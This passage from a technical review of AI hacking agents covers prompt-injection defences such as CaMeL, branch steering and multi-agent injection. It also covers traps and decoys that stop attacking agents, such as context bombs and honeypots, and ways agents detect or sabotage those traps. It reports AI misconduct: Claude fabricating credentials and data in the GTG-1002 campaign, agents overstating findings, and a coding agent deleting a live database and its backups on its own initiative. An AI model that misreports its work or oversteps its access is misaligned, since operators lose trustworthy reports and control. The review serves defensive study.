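    run(check, target=booking_site)
```

The reader sees the planted text and may well be misled by it. But it can't run anything and can only return a server from the list and a version made of two numbers. If it returns the planted command instead, the interpreter rejects the answer. Before each check runs, the policy confirms that the target is in scope and that the check comes from the firm's own library.

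The page can still give a false version. The program would then run the wrong checks and might report that a vulnerable server is safe. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states this limit formally for agents with a fixed plan and a quarantined reader: an injection cannot add a call to the plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan will use that answer.

Wrong answers are more dangerous when they determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call an attack that exploits this "branch steering". They built a separated agent that operates a desktop computer and showed that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make it click through to a hostile site. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the attacker only had to supply a false one.

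Restricted answers limit the opponent's choices. A plan that asks $n$ questions with $k$ permitted answers each can take at most $k^n$ routes, so ten yes-or-no questions allow at most 1,024. A firm could have software examine every route before the test starts. If a route includes a check that might crash a server, the firm should assume that the opponent will use a hostile page to steer the agent onto it.

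Branches can also leak information despite the tags. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that branches on the reader's answer, and an injection that makes this answer depend on a private note. An observer can then infer something about the note from what the agent does next, even if no message contains any of it. To stop this, the interpreter has to track what influenced each branch as well as where each value came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's current interpreter misses some of these influences.

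### When separated agents talk to each other

Many hacking frameworks use several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee for one agent does not extend to a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a coworker a Slack message summarizing job applicants. They planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their plans. But the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The messaging agent treated the whole request as an order from its user and sent the email.

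The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. One carries instructions, which may not depend on anything a tool returned, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's planner never sees. Across the five models, the average rate of successful attacks was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. These were fixed attacks, but the case for the design depends more on how it limits the possible calls than on the score. A new message doesn't help an attacker if the planner never reads it, but a bug in the interpreter would help.

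CaMeL's protection lowered the success rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner fixed its plan before the data was available, and the data then required a step that the plan didn't include.

A penetration tester would worry more about another failure. When some sub-agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or period, they returned data for a similar one, and the program continued as if nothing had changed. In the hospital's test, the same error could put one server's results under another server's name. A scope check wouldn't detect this if both servers were in scope.

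### A tester has to read the target

An office assistant can often plan its work in advance, because sending a calendar to a colleague takes the same steps whatever the calendar contains. But a penetration tester learns what to do next from the target. An unexpected error message may suggest a flaw that wasn't in the plan, and a password in a script may give access to a machine the agent didn't know existed. The agents that solved Zero Energy worked this way. A reader that returns only a product name and version would discard the odd detail that reveals the flaw.

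Foerster and colleagues applied advance planning to desktop tasks, using a planner that writes branches for everything it expects might appear on the screen. Its plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's plans on office tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of desktop tasks. Desktop software is fairly predictable, and most websites handle cookie notices in similar ways. An unmapped hospital network is much less predictable, so an agent would probably lose more performance there. Neither Foerster's group nor Peters-Gill's tested a hacking agent.

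Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. An agent with an open shell and orders to find a way in is about as general-purpose as an agent can be, so in practice its designers have to choose how much separation between hostile text and the agent's actions to give up.

One compromise is to plan in stages. After each stage, the planner receives a few facts in fixed formats, such as open ports, software versions and whether a login worked, and writes the next short program. The target's own text never reaches the planner. This works well for scanning and checking for known flaws, which have predictable results, but poorly for finding new flaws.

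Letting the agent that reads untrusted content write free-text summaries preserves more detail, but no longer guarantees that injected instructions stay out of them. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a pair of agents in which one read untrusted content, had no dangerous tools, and passed structured summaries to a second agent that did. The injection still appeared in the summary in 63.7% of cases. The structure made it harder for the second agent to act on the injection, but an attacker could get around this by learning to write instructions that fit the format. *Twin Agent* (2026) relies on the observation that successful injections against the strongest models seem to need a fairly long text. If so, tightly limiting how much text passes between the agents would help, at least until someone finds a shorter attack.

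Some hacking frameworks already work partly this way. In Incalmo, for example, the planner specifies goals, and separate services model the network and work out the attack paths. T Y and Nath rate Incalmo as moderately exposed to planted text and the other ten multi-agent frameworks as highly exposed. They note that someone could still manipulate Incalmo's shared attack graph, which maps possible routes through the network.

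An operator can also let the exposed agent read everything and choose its own attacks on the target, while other components hold the firm's keys, store the findings and check every address against the contract. A person can approve unusual requests, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers let unsafe actions through. If these components and the network limits around them work, a hijacker can't take the firm's keys, copy the stored findings or turn the agent on another company. The hijacker can still misuse any password the agent needs for its current step, make it run the most disruptive attack the rules permit, or lead it away from the server with the real flaw.

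## Traps that stop, delay or divert an attacking agent

A defender can defeat an offensive agent without taking control of it. Mantis, the program by Pasquini and colleagues that hijacks attackers, could also keep them busy in an endless fake file store. Most later traps also work without hijacking the agent, by changing what it finds and relying on it to draw the wrong conclusion.

The table sorts traps by their effect, though a single decoy can have more than one.

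| Effect | How the trap works | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Planted text sets off the safety controls of the model or its provider | The run |
| Delay | False leads, puzzles or slow services use up the agent's steps | Time and money |
| Diversion | A decoy looks better than the real system, or the real system looks like a decoy | The target |
| Alert | The agent uses a decoy password or file, which notifies the defender | Secrecy |

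*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents the first systematic set of these traps. It describes 15 techniques and provides a tool, CHeaT, that plants the traps in file names, logs, web pages and service banners. The defender has to set them before the attack, without knowing the agent's instructions, and keep the system usable. The planted text therefore goes where ordinary users won't see it, such as comments in a page's code or unused configuration fields.

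Most of the techniques exploit the habits of language models and contain no hidden instructions. Some use an obvious textbook flaw as bait, as Mantis's decoys do. Others rely on the models' tendency to follow one lead to its end before trying another. PentestGPT kept only the last five commands in its chat history, which probably made it harder for the agent to notice that it was repeating the same steps.

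CHeaT protected all 11 practice machines in the test. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues assume nobody steps in when an agent gets stuck, because an agent that needs a person's help loses its speed advantage. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who runs many agents unattended, but less so for one who wants a single company's data and can check on the agent.

Fixed traps of this kind did not reduce the number of successful attacks in a later test with newer models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted 13 of them, drawn from CHeaT and Mantis, around 15 web applications with known flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 each attacked every application through a recent automated version of PentestGPT, and a pairing of model and application counted as a success if any of three attempts worked. The attackers succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings both without traps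 and with all 13 in place.

The agents ignored six of the traps because the bait was unrelated to what they were trying at the time. They gave up on another five after one or two quick checks. The last two failed because the agents already had a working attack on the real target and continued with it. CHeaT's own test used different targets and older agents, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but the later test is a better guide to current attackers.

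### Making the model refuse

One weakness on CHeaT's list is that developers train leading models to refuse certain subjects, and the companies that host models often filter for them too. A defender may be able to stop an attack, even by a model that is hard to fool, by getting the model to read about one of those subjects.

Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, calls this kind of text a context bomb. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) reports a July test of five leading models. Each agent received the keys of a low-privilege user in an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. One version of the account had no decoys, and the other had a single canary, a fake stored secret whose value was a short text on a sensitive subject. Texts on biological subjects worked best on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those on subjects politically sensitive in China worked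 best on the Chinese models.

Across 152 scored runs, agents gained administrator access in 57% of runs without the trap and 5% of runs with it. The share of runs in which they completed at least one attack path fell from 91% to 15%. Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of its runs without the trap and in none with it. Kimi K2.6 was the hardest to stop, but the share of its runs with at least one completed path still fell from 80% to 22%.

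Most strings that stop a model in an otherwise empty conversation failed in the middle of an attack, after the model had read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit discarded most of its candidate texts and kept those that worked in trials. The 5% figure therefore applies to texts selected to work on leading models, which will probably be less effective against an unfamiliar model.

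The account without the trap had no canary at all, so the test can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of finding a decoy. Tracebit's next study suggests that the text caused most of the effect, because its baseline included ordinary canaries and the agents still reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs.

Tracebit dropped runs that failed for unrelated reasons, such as a model being unavailable or running out of room for text. If the 152 runs were split equally among the models, each model had about 15 in each condition. A model with no successes in 15 runs could still have a true success rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

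A context bomb can also stop an authorised tester's agent or the company's own AI assistant. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects models the company doesn't use. It also argues that an assistant fixing one fault is less likely to open the decoy than an attacker who lists every secret in the account.

### Wasting time and money

In October, Tracebit extended the term "context bomb" to traps that aren't designed to trigger a refusal. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tests nine techniques on seven models in 773 runs, with roughly ten runs for each model in each condition. The agents had two hours to reach any of nine objectives in an Amazon account, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. With all nine techniques in place, the mean number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23, and only 13 of 70 runs reached any objective.

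The cost of the model per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10, a 23-fold increase. These figures cover six models, because Tracebit lacked complete cost records for GPT-5.6 Cyber. They include spending on runs that achieved nothing:

$$\text{cost per objective} = \frac{\text{spending on all runs}}{\text{objectives reached in all runs}}$$

Spending per run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, depending on the model, so most of the increase came from agents reaching fewer objectives. An extra $30 would hardly deter a thief who expects to sell a company's data. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel. GLM-5.3, for example, reached an objective in two of ten runs against all nine traps. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once with probability

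$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eight of its ten runs against the full set of traps. Its average run took 81 minutes instead of 9, cost $21.77 instead of $5.55, and completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4. The delay only helps a defender who uses the extra time.

How much time defenders need depends on how they respond. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in an earlier Tracebit benchmark, the top models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave the defender about eight minutes' warning. Staged encryption, one of the October techniques, draws the agent into cracking encrypted material. It raised GLM-5.3's mean time to its first objective from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes, though GLM still reached an objective in all ten runs. The extra 27 minutes is much longer than the eight minutes' warning from canaries, but still less than the hour that Roth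 says a company can take to decide to shut down a production system.

Tracebit excluded refusals, blocks by the model's provider and technical failures from the October results, so ordinary refusals don't inflate the defence's figures. But if some traps made refusals or crashes more likely, the remaining runs aren't a fair sample of all the attacks. Tracebit also designed the environment and the traps, and it is adding the techniques to its product. The large differences between conditions are good evidence that the traps work in that environment, but the exact percentages may not carry over to a real company's account.

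### Turning the agent away from real targets

The simplest of the October techniques was a forged penetration-test report that labelled the real targets as canaries. Used alone, it cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 across GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Some agents accepted the warnings and stopped early, leaving exploitable systems untouched.

Most diversions offer the agent something more attractive than the real target. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a decoy page that shows few signs of a flaw at first, then stronger ones if the agent keeps probing. Their test application also had a real page that let an attacker insert database commands and stayed open throughout.

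The AgentTrap test covered eight agents with two models each, and every combination ran three times. Attacks on the real page succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defence (95.8%) and in 38 with AgentTrap (79.2%). Five of the eight lost successes came from two combinations, CAI and PentestAgent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while four of the eight agents succeeded every time. The trap therefore worked well on a few combinations and had no effect on most.

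AgentTrap also asks the agent for the key to its paid AI service, presenting the key as something the exploit needs. It got the key in 9 of 48 runs, all from CAI and PentestAgent. CAI handed over the key even though its instructions tell the model to check replies for malicious content. The models in AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Strix was more reliably protected because it runs its hacking tools in a sandbox that can't reach the key.

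AgentSnare had better results with a decoy that grows as the agent explores it. A program in front of the real site advertises a maintenance login in places that testers usually check, such as comments in the page's code. The login leads to a fake computer. When the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent seems to be looking for and includes a lead to follow next. Ordinary software checks each new file against a record of everything invented so far and handles later requests for that file. Any change the agent makes is still there when it looks again.

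AgentSnare addresses the two main reasons the fixed traps failed by using bait that fits what the agent is trying to do and survives a quick check. In a test of four models on 15 applications, it cut the number of model-application pairings in which the attack succeeded from 29 of 60 to zero. Cowrie, an established honeypot that offers a fake command line prepared in advance, left 19. HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write its replies, left 13. All three advertised the same login, so the difference came from what the agents found after they entered.

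Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using another model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, as the attacker. With no defence in place, it exploited 6 of the 15 applications. When a stronger general model wrote the decoys, the attacker exploited 4 without the record-keeping software and 1 with it. It exploited none when facing the full system, which uses a small trained model. Attackers seem to recognise inconsistent decoys even when the text is good.

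The real site stayed reachable in these tests, and each run ended after 200 tool calls. The agents spent about half of their calls in the decoy, so an attacker with a larger budget might still find the real flaw. The decoy protected the site partly by leading agents to treat the task as finished, and 648 of their 724 claims of success rested on evidence from the decoy. The observed zero is also uncertain because only 29 pairings were exploitable in the first place. If those were independent, the decoy's true failure rate could be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence.

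In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the application's source code before any attack, predicts where an attacker will strike and designs fake pages and credentials. A fixed program called a router then monitors each visitor and marks any that show common attack patterns as suspects. If a suspect opens a decoy, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted places, the router treats it as a confirmed attacker and sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The defence therefore doesn't rely on the agent preferring the decoy.

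The defence reduced real break-ins by Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 applications to 5. It reduced those by ARTEX running DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 20 of 40 to zero, although nine of the 40 applications had no valid defended run. The researchers had used Opus and the same 40 applications to develop the defence, so these results partly reflect performance on familiar material. On 20 new applications, the defence reduced ARTEX's break-ins from 15 to zero.

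On the first 40 applications, the router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after six requests and 27 seconds. ARTEX then successfully attacked the copy, rather than the real application, on 14 of the first 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. Over two versions of the defence and 120 tasks, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. In one run, it worked out from a failed login that a leaked administrator password was a decoy, then reported a fake key from the same file as real.

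Linking the attacker's requests was easier for the router than it would be on the internet, because they all came through one entrance. On the internet, an attacker could change address and appear to be a new visitor. Roh and colleagues also didn't compare using the copy with blocking confirmed attackers. Blocking might have protected the real application just as well, though the attacker would have learned that they had been detected.

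### Raising an alert

*Optional Traps* compares deception with an ordinary repair. The target was a records service with a debug page that leaked the real access key. A small model with 4 billion parameters attacked it 20 times in each of three conditions. It exported the records every time when the page leaked the real key, and never when the page was removed or served a canary key instead.

Deception gave no more protection than closing the leak, but it helped detect the agent. The agent used the fake key planted as bait in 19 of 20 sessions, and each time the system cut off its access for 15 minutes. The bait worked because it replaced the leak. In an earlier trial, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored every decoy placed beside the real leak and reached the records in six requests.

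A company can make this kind of repair only if it knows about the flaw, so decoys are more useful against flaws that nobody has found yet. A test with one known leak can't measure that benefit. Roh's defence is closer to facing an unknown flaw, because its designers didn't tell the planning model which flaw to expect. The model named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for the first ARTEX test, but the router caught the attackers that went on to probe elsewhere.

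An alert is also easier to act on when the response is small and reversible. In a separate cloud test in *Optional Traps*, the system refused the attacker's request within 303 milliseconds of the start of a decoy login, while all 100 requests from another client went through. Automatically cutting off one visitor avoids the hour of discussion that shutting down a whole system may take.

Such a cut-off can also block a legitimate client. In one exercise, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but fetched the debug page, used the key that looked leaked instead, and lost its access. This happened only once, with a small model, but companies that let AI agents use their systems can no longer assume that any client that touches a decoy is an attacker.

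### Why the results differ

The table lists the main results. The studies measure success differently, so the rows show changes within each study and can't be used to rank the defences.

| Study | Where the agent meets the trap | Baseline | Successful attacks, baseline | Successful attacks, with traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracebit, July | In a stored secret | No decoys | 57% of runs | 5% of runs |
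| Tracebit, October | Across the account | Ordinary canaries | 70 of 71 runs | 13 of 70 runs |
| AgentTrap | Beside the real flaw | No defence | 46 of 48 runs | 38 of 48 runs |
| AgentSnare | Beside the real site, with signs leading to it | No defence | 29 of 60 pairings | 0 of 60 pairings |
| Roh and colleagues, new applications | In front of the real site | No defence | 15 of 20 tasks | 0 of 20 tasks |
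| *Optional Traps* | In place of the leak | Leak already closed | 0 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |

Placement explains much of the difference in the traps' results. An agent that finds a real flaw early has no reason to investigate a decoy next to it, which is probably why AgentTrap had so little effect on most agents. AgentSnare's decoy also sits beside the real target, but signs lead to it and it has enough material to keep the agent occupied. Once Roh's router has confirmed an attack, the agent no longer has a choice of target.

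When a study tests deception only on an undefended target, the measured benefit includes protection that an ordinary repair or filter could have provided. In *Optional Traps*, a decoy cut successful attacks from 20 of 20 to zero when a leak was left open, but prevented no additional attacks when the leak was closed. The other academic tests have no such comparison, so their large drops don't show how much deception would add to a well-maintained system.

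The effect of model strength depends on the trap. Context bombs worked completely on Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest attackers in that test, because they exploit safeguards that leading developers build into their models. Traps that rely on deceiving the agent tend to work better on weaker models. AgentTrap stole keys from DeepSeek's Flash model more often than from its Pro model, and Astra got past all nine October traps in most runs. However, AgentSnare stopped Opus 4.6, which had exploited 13 of 15 applications, though that study did not test an attacker as capable as Astra.

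### Agents that expect traps

An attacker can most easily defeat a context bomb by using a model that doesn't refuse. Tracebit hasn't tested uncensored models, whose makers or users have removed the refusals. It tested the Chinese models through Chinese providers, whose own filters probably caused part of the effect. An attacker who ran the same models on private hardware would avoid those filters. The ARTEX users who favour DeepSeek Flash may still be vulnerable if they rent it from a Chinese provider, since a provider can allow hacking and still block political subjects.

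Attackers can help their agents recognize decoys by explaining the signs in the prompt. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compares two versions of an attacking agent with the same tools and the same three openly available models. In one version, the prompt explained what known signs of honeypots mean, such as a login that accepts nonsense usernames. The agents without this explanation identified 19% of 1,008 honeypot services, and the agents with it identified 97%. Both versions saw nearly the same signs, but without the explanation the models usually failed to connect them with deception.

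The 97% applies to three well-known honeypot programs, and the clues described signs of those same three. A custom decoy would be harder to recognise. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran Rouxii with GPT-5.4 against AgentSnare, and Rouxii exploited none of the 15 applications. This is weak evidence, because it had exploited only three without the defence. Rouxii did become more careful, though: 77.6% of its claims of success rested on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for the unwarned GPT-5.4 agent.

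An agent that looks for traps can also mistake real systems for decoys. Suppose that 5% of a company's hosts are decoys, and the agent flags 97% of the decoys and 10% of the real hosts. Among 1,000 hosts, it flags 48.5 of the 50 decoys on average and 95 of the 950 real hosts. The share of flagged hosts that are real is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.97} \approx 0.66$$

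So about two thirds of the flagged hosts are real, even though the agent flags nearly every decoy. Real hosts outnumber decoys by so much that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces most of the flags.

Rouxii's measured false-alarm rate is much lower than the 10% in this example. With clues, it wrongly flagged a real service in 1 of 142 cases, or 0.7%. At that rate, only about 12% of flagged hosts would be real. Without clues, the rate was 4.9%, and for PentestGPT and HackingBuddyGPT it was about 19%. But Cordeiro and colleagues measured false alarms on only one kind of real service, a remote login server. They had no real industrial equipment to compare with their industrial honeypots, and one login server in a laboratory doesn't represent the wide range of servers a company runs.

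Skipping flagged hosts can help the agent even when most of the flags are wrong. In the 10% example, the agent skips 95 real hosts and has about 855 left, with only one or two decoys among them. If it attacked 20 hosts at random from the full set, it would have about a 64% chance of hitting at least one decoy. Skipping the flagged hosts lowers that chance to about 3%. This works well for a criminal who will take any victim, but less well for a spy who needs a particular server and has a 10% chance of skipping it.

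Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, turn this trade-off into a rule for spending a limited budget. Their agent first rejects hosts that look strongly like honeypots. It then ranks the others by a score:

$$s_i = b_i V_i - (1 - b_i)P - \mu c_i$$

Here $b_i$ measures how genuine host $i$ looks, from 0 to 1, and $V_i$ is the severity of its flaw. $P$ is the penalty for entering a honeypot, and $c_i$ is what the agent has already spent on the host. The factor $\mu$ grows when the agent spends too fast. The last term makes the agent less likely to keep working on one host, a behaviour that delaying traps exploit.

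After breaking in, the agent runs a few commands and checks whether the host can connect to an outside machine. If the results look wrong, it leaves. Xie and colleagues set up their test so that only real hosts could make this connection. Many well-secured servers also block outgoing connections, so an agent using this check would abandon some real targets.

Defenders can raise an agent's false-alarm rate on purpose. In Tracebit's October test, a forged report led agents to mistake real targets for canaries. For an attacker, a false-alarm rate measured on an ordinary server is a poor guide to how the agent will do when the owner is trying to make real servers look fake.

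Suspicion alone can also reduce the damage. Cox reports that warning an agent about possible deception made it significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. This fits with Rouxii's results, because a warning makes an agent cautious without showing it which systems to avoid. When Cordeiro and colleagues told their agents that honeypots were present, the agents without clues decided to avoid 23.0% of the targets they had planned to attack, and the agents with clues decided to avoid 40.1%. Both groups avoided some real services. In remarks at the Black Hat security conference quoted by Tracebit, OpenAI similarly advised defenders that decoy credentials slow an agent down because it can't be sure which credentials are safe to use.

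Recognising a trap doesn't always keep an agent out of it. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers, and concluded that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on humans. Roh and colleagues cite the same research as finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised.

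An agent may also attack the decoy. Rouxii's designers gave it ways to sabotage honeypots, and the agents with clues chose to use them in 655 of 663 cases. One attack made an industrial honeypot stop answering while its ports still appeared open, and the honeypot recorded nothing. A defender who assumes that an empty honeypot log means safety could miss the intrusion, so defenders also need to check that the honeypot still answers properly.

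## False findings and damaged targets

An offensive agent can make mistakes even when nobody is working against it and it attacks only systems it has permission to attack. It may reach a false conclusion, run a harmful command or give its operator a false report. In the hospital's test, the agent might wrongly conclude that a password works, crash the booking site, or report that it tested 40 servers when it reached only 12.

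One of these errors can cause another, as when an agent misreads a server's version and chooses an exploit that crashes the server. But each can also happen alone. An agent with accurate information can still delete the wrong file, and one that did its work correctly can still exaggerate the result. A firm therefore needs more than one safeguard to catch all three, because a filter for dangerous commands won't catch a false report.

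### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the operators posed as employees of security firms and used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

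Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw or using stolen credentials. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how many claims were false, so the case provides no error rate. In a press report in the AI Incident Database, the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont doubts that the campaign was novel, saying the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic's admission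 about false claims is easier to believe, because it reflects badly on its product.

A spy or thief learns that a password is false as soon as someone tries it. The mistake wastes time, and the failed login may alert the defender. Invented data can mislead an attacker for longer, because there is no failed login to show that it is false.

A client who pays for a test is in a worse position than an attacker, who can succeed with one working route among many false ones. The client needs the whole list of findings to be right, and rarely repeats the attack to check. If the report lists a flaw that doesn't exist, staff waste time looking for it. If it says a server is secure when the agent never tested it, the mistake may stay hidden until a real attacker gets in.

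Some attackers have since built checks into their systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose system retested each finding to confirm that it gave access before adding it to a report. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, tested stolen keys in batches before using or selling them. A Chinese-speaking espionage group told its agents to provide evidence for each flaw and tried its exploits on lab copies of the products. False findings therefore probably hinder these attackers less than they hindered GTG-1002, though Anthropic doesn't measure the difference.

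### How often agents report flaws that don't exist

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with ten professional testers on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which has a supervisor, sub-agents and a module that tries to reproduce findings. The table shows how many of the submitted findings were valid.

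| Tester | Findings | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, combined | 71 | 69 (97%) |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) |

Of the agents' 41 findings, 14 were false (34%), compared with 2 of the professionals' 71 (3%). The gap between agents and professionals is clear, but the samples are too small to rank the agents against each other. For example, nine valid findings out of 11 are consistent with a true validity rate from 48% to 98%, at 95% confidence.

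ARTEMIS tried default passwords on a website and wrongly reported that it had logged in. It had relied on the standard code for a successful web request, but that code meant only that the server had sent a page, and the page was the login form again. A person looking at a browser would have noticed the login form immediately.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three practice applications with 108 known flaws. Most of the team works for Ethiack, a security company. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall results. Its precision was 81.24%, meaning that share of its reported findings matched a known flaw after duplicates were removed. The other 19 or so in every 100 counted as false, though a few may have been real flaws missing from the list.

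No agent found every known flaw in a single run, so testers have reason to run an agent several times and merge the results. Over three runs, Strix with Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled the share of known flaws it found and remained fairly precise, but PentAGI with the same model became much less precise. Merging can lower precision because a real flaw counts only once however many runs find it, while each run can add new false findings. Suppose three runs each find the same 10 real flaws and report 3 different false ones. Each run has a precision of 77%, but the merged list has 10 real flaws and 9 false ones, a precision of 53%.

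### Reproducing a finding before reporting it

A testing firm can require validation, a separate check that reproduces each finding before it goes into the report. The validator repeats the agent's steps in a fresh session and looks for an effect that only a real flaw would produce. For ARTEMIS's supposed login, the validator could request a page that only logged-in users can see. It could also try a password it knows is wrong. If that password gets the same reply as the one the agent used, the reply isn't evidence of a successful login.

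The best checks test what an attack does instead of relying on a model's opinion. AWE, a web-testing agent (He et al.), loads each attack in a real browser to see whether the injected code runs. This removes findings in which the attack looks correct but does nothing. GTG-1002's system used callbacks, in which a successful exploit makes the target contact a server that the attacker controls. A callback confirms only that an exploit worked, which may be why false claims about passwords and data still got through.

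Validation can accept false findings and reject real ones. Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 findings were false even though it had a module for checking them. A validator that uses a model similar to the agent's may misread a server's reply in the same way.

A validator can also dismiss real flaws. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 judged alerts from a source code scanner and wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. It missed only 1.1% of flaws that let attackers inject database commands, but 84.5% of those involving weak hashing, an unsafe way of scrambling data such as passwords. Sometimes it treated a flaw as only a matter of good practice or assumed a protection that didn't exist.

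Suppose a validator screens 100 findings with the same mix as in Lin's study, 66 real and 34 false. If it removes 90% of the false findings and, as in *Sifting the Noise*, 22% of the real ones, about 51 real findings and 3 false ones remain. Precision rises from 66% to 94%, but the client doesn't learn of 15 real flaws. A firm can avoid this loss by listing unconfirmed findings separately instead of deleting them.

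An opponent can make a false finding reproducible. T Y and Nath warn that hostile text can lead an agent to produce a deceptive security assessment, and a decoy can have the same effect without containing any instructions. AgentSnare's decoys stay consistent when an agent looks at them again, so a validator that repeats the attack over the network may confirm the false result. The hospital could find out whether the finding is real by checking it against its own list of servers, which an outside opponent can't easily change.

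### How an attack breaks a working service

Each time a validator reproduces an exploit, it attacks the target again and may break it. The risk is especially high with memory corruption. For example, a program may set aside a fixed amount of memory for an input such as a username. If it doesn't check the input's length, a longer input overwrites the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the code to run next. The attacker tries to replace that address with one that leads to code they choose. The correct address depends on the exact version of the software and how the system has arranged its memory. If the address is wrong, the program usually crashes, and everyone using it loses the service.

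*Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) reports that commercial testing platforms such as Pentera and NodeZero avoid these flaws because of the risk of a crash. They prove access with harmless actions, such as making the target look up an internet address. Many AI agents instead run newly written exploits directly on the target without first testing them on a copy.

Attacks that work as intended can also cause damage by changing stored data. In SQL injection, the attacker's input becomes part of a database command. An input that makes the command's condition true for every record may display the whole table if the command is a search, but erase it if the command is a deletion. The agent often can't tell from outside which command its input will reach.

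Several agents can cause harm together even when each one is careful. Many systems lock an account after a few failed logins, so five sub-agents that each try one password on a nurse's account could lock the nurse out. Scans also add up, and Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan can slow critical services much as a deliberate overload would. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and GTG-1002's system carried out several operations per second at its peak.

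No detailed public account from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an AI agent damaging a client's live systems while doing authorised security work within its scope. The lack of such accounts is weak evidence of safety, because testing firms and their clients rarely publish their failures. Lin's group saw no unsafe activity, but a researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. Conde and colleagues did not measure destructive behaviour. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a criminal who ran automated exploitation against live systems, but doesn't say whether anything broke.

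The closest documented case involves ordinary programming. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* relays an account from Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS. Crane says the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was assigned routine work in a test environment. It found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem on its own. With a single request to the company's hosting provider, it deleted the live database and all the backups stored with it.

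The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), by the security research firm IANS. IANS blames excessive access and fragile backups as well as the agent. The case matters for penetration testing because an offensive agent regularly runs into credentials that don't work and has to find a way around them.

### Small risks over a long run

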